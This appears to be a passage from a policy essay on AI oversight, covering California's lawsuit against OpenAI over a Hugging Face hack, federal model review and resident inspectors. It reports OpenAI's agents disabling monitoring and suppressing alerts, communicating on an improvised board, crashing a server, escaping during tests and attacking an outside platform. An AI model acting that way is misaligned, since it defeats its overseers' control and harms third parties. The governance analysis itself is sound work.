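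The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries, The Vanguard USA reports, citing the news site CyberScoop. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

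OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his statement that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

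Both sides could be right about the facts. A company can give many briefings without answering the questions in a subpoena, because it decides what to put in a briefing. The state chooses the questions in a subpoena, and a false answer can be a serious offence. But OpenAI's lawyers have reason to be cautious about written answers, since at least eight other states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. The court will need to compare the questions with the replies, and neither set is fully public.

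The complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. That isn't a good reason to ignore the evidence, but it is a strong argument for requiring every developer to report such incidents, so that honest companies are at less of a disadvantage.

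Naming the Foundation as a defendant is also awkward, because its board is supposed to oversee the company and the two now share an interest in defeating the lawsuit. A member of the SSC who thinks the monitoring was poor may get legal advice not to write that down.

#### What the court could do

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may not see this account if the parties settle before trial. For now, discovery is probably the state's best chance of learning things that OpenAI didn't choose to tell it.

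The fines are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted each of a million people who had read a misleading promise, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the fines if he can identify those profits.

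The process is slow. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner than a final judgment, but the state would need evidence of continuing danger, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

Alabama also announced a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). A coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such testing was safe. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents this last point as a demand, but OpenAI could legally refuse it because the coalition's letter isn't a court order. Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress in September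 to require safety tests and uniform incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), which suggests that they didn't think their existing powers were enough.

### Why a review may not bind

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may release a new model even if the federal government tests it and finds that it can break into hospital networks.

An evaluator that can't block a release can still be useful. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can't order an airline to change anything, but regulators and companies adopt most of its recommendations. It publishes its findings, so an airline that ignores a recommendation has to explain why after the next crash. Secret findings create much less pressure, because a developer can reject advice without embarrassment if only it and a few officials know the test results.

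A fixed deadline can also weaken a review. The first draft of Trump's order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. If evaluators needed 12 days to find a serious flaw, the company needed 14 to fix it, and the evaluators needed another 12 to check the repair, the review would take 38 days. That fits within 90 days, but a 30-day window would leave only four days to check the repair, or none if the company took 18 days to fix the flaw. Without a deadline, however, a slow or timid agency could hold up a good model for months. Stopping the clock while the company works on a repair would be fairer to both sides.

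The government also keeps the framework's criteria secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' later *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says that the White House had not released it. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, but not the procedure. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. The government could publish what the tests cover and the standard for passing without revealing the questions. If the rules stay secret, Congress can't tell whether the NSA treats a company the president likes in the same way as one he has blacklisted.

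The order also gives the government a say in which trusted partners get a model early, with no published criteria for choosing them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern is plausible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

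Voluntary access also lets companies choose which models to submit. Suppose developers build ten models in a year, two of them dangerous, and have a fair idea which two. If they submit only the other eight, the evaluators will truthfully report that every model they tested was safe. This may not happen often, because a company known for withholding models could lose customers. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Such pressure could get more models tested, but it depends on how much a company sells to the government rather than on how dangerous its models are.

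### Supervisors who stay

Nuclear plants, like large banks, must admit inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at power plants, where they can walk around unannounced. A government could do the same at frontier AI developers. Its staff would resemble the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted, except that the companies couldn't remove them.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how a resident inspector might help. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. An inspector with access to the incident log would have had about two weeks between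 the June warning and the attack to ask why the evaluation was still running. The inspector might also have missed the danger, as OpenAI's staff did, but would have had no release deadline and so less reason to hope that the problem was minor.

#### Capture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and legal power to stop it, but in 2001 it gave way to the owner over a safety shutdown. The agency suspected that part of the reactor might be cracked, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by 31 December. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely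 to save the owner money.

Bank supervisors made a similar mistake with Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. They had seen many of the bank's problems but were slow to force it to fix them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

Both cases show that power and information aren't enough if officials hesitate to use them, though neither shows that supervision does more harm than good. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't become too friendly with the people they oversee. A rule that automatically halts an evaluation after certain events, such as an agent reaching the open internet, would also help. The inspector would no longer have to persuade a reluctant superior to stop the evaluation, and the company would have to persuade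 the inspector to allow a restart.

#### Cost

Employing forty supervisors at each of six developers would be affordable. At $500,000 a year each, including equipment and overheads, they would cost $120 million a year. The companies could pay this through fees, as nuclear plants do for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. The fees should go to the agency under a formula fixed in advance, so that a company can't reward a lenient supervisor or punish a strict one.

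Finding 240 suitable people would be much harder. They would need to understand frontier models well enough to contradict the engineers who built them, and governments usually pay less than the companies do. If the first hundred supervisors were weak, developers would spend a lot of time explaining things to them, with little gain in safety. A government might do better to start with ten good people at each of the two or three largest developers and expand only as it finds more.

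Delay is another drawback, and it would partly affect the public. A week's pause may keep a useful medical tool from patients or a defensive tool from hospitals under attack. It could also put careful developers behind competitors in countries without supervisors. These problems come mostly from the power to stop, since an inspector who only reads logs and asks questions would slow a company very little.

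#### State power

The most serious objection is that permanent supervision would give a government too much influence over a technology it also wants to use. An official with access to every unreleased model could pass the most capable ones to the armed forces. A president could threaten to block a company's next release until it dropped its limits on using its models for surveillance. Developers have good reason to take this objection seriously after what happened to Anthropic in 2026, and so do citizens who care little for the developers.

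Secrecy makes such abuse easier, so the supervisor shouldn't belong to an intelligence agency. The two tasks could also go to different bodies, with a civilian office stationing the inspectors and a court approving any stop longer than a few days. Inspectors could still halt a test at once if they saw agents attacking a hospital, but a president who wanted to punish a company would soon have to show a judge evidence.

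Courts are only a limited check because judges know little about AI and often defer to the government on national security, as September's ruling against Anthropic suggests. A statute could reduce this deference by listing the dangers that justify a stop and requiring the government to publish its reasons, except for genuinely secret details.

Legislators can give inspectors access to incident logs and require every developer to report escapes within 72 hours, including escapes during tests, without giving officials the power to stop a developer's work. These rules would have told California about the Hugging Face attack and, if governments shared such reports, could have warned Australia sooner. They would also carry less risk of political abuse, since an official who can only inspect a model can't block its release to extract concessions. A permanent power to stop work is more dangerous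 if officials misuse it. The case for it is strongest for training and testing, where an agent may escape before a judge reads the first filing.
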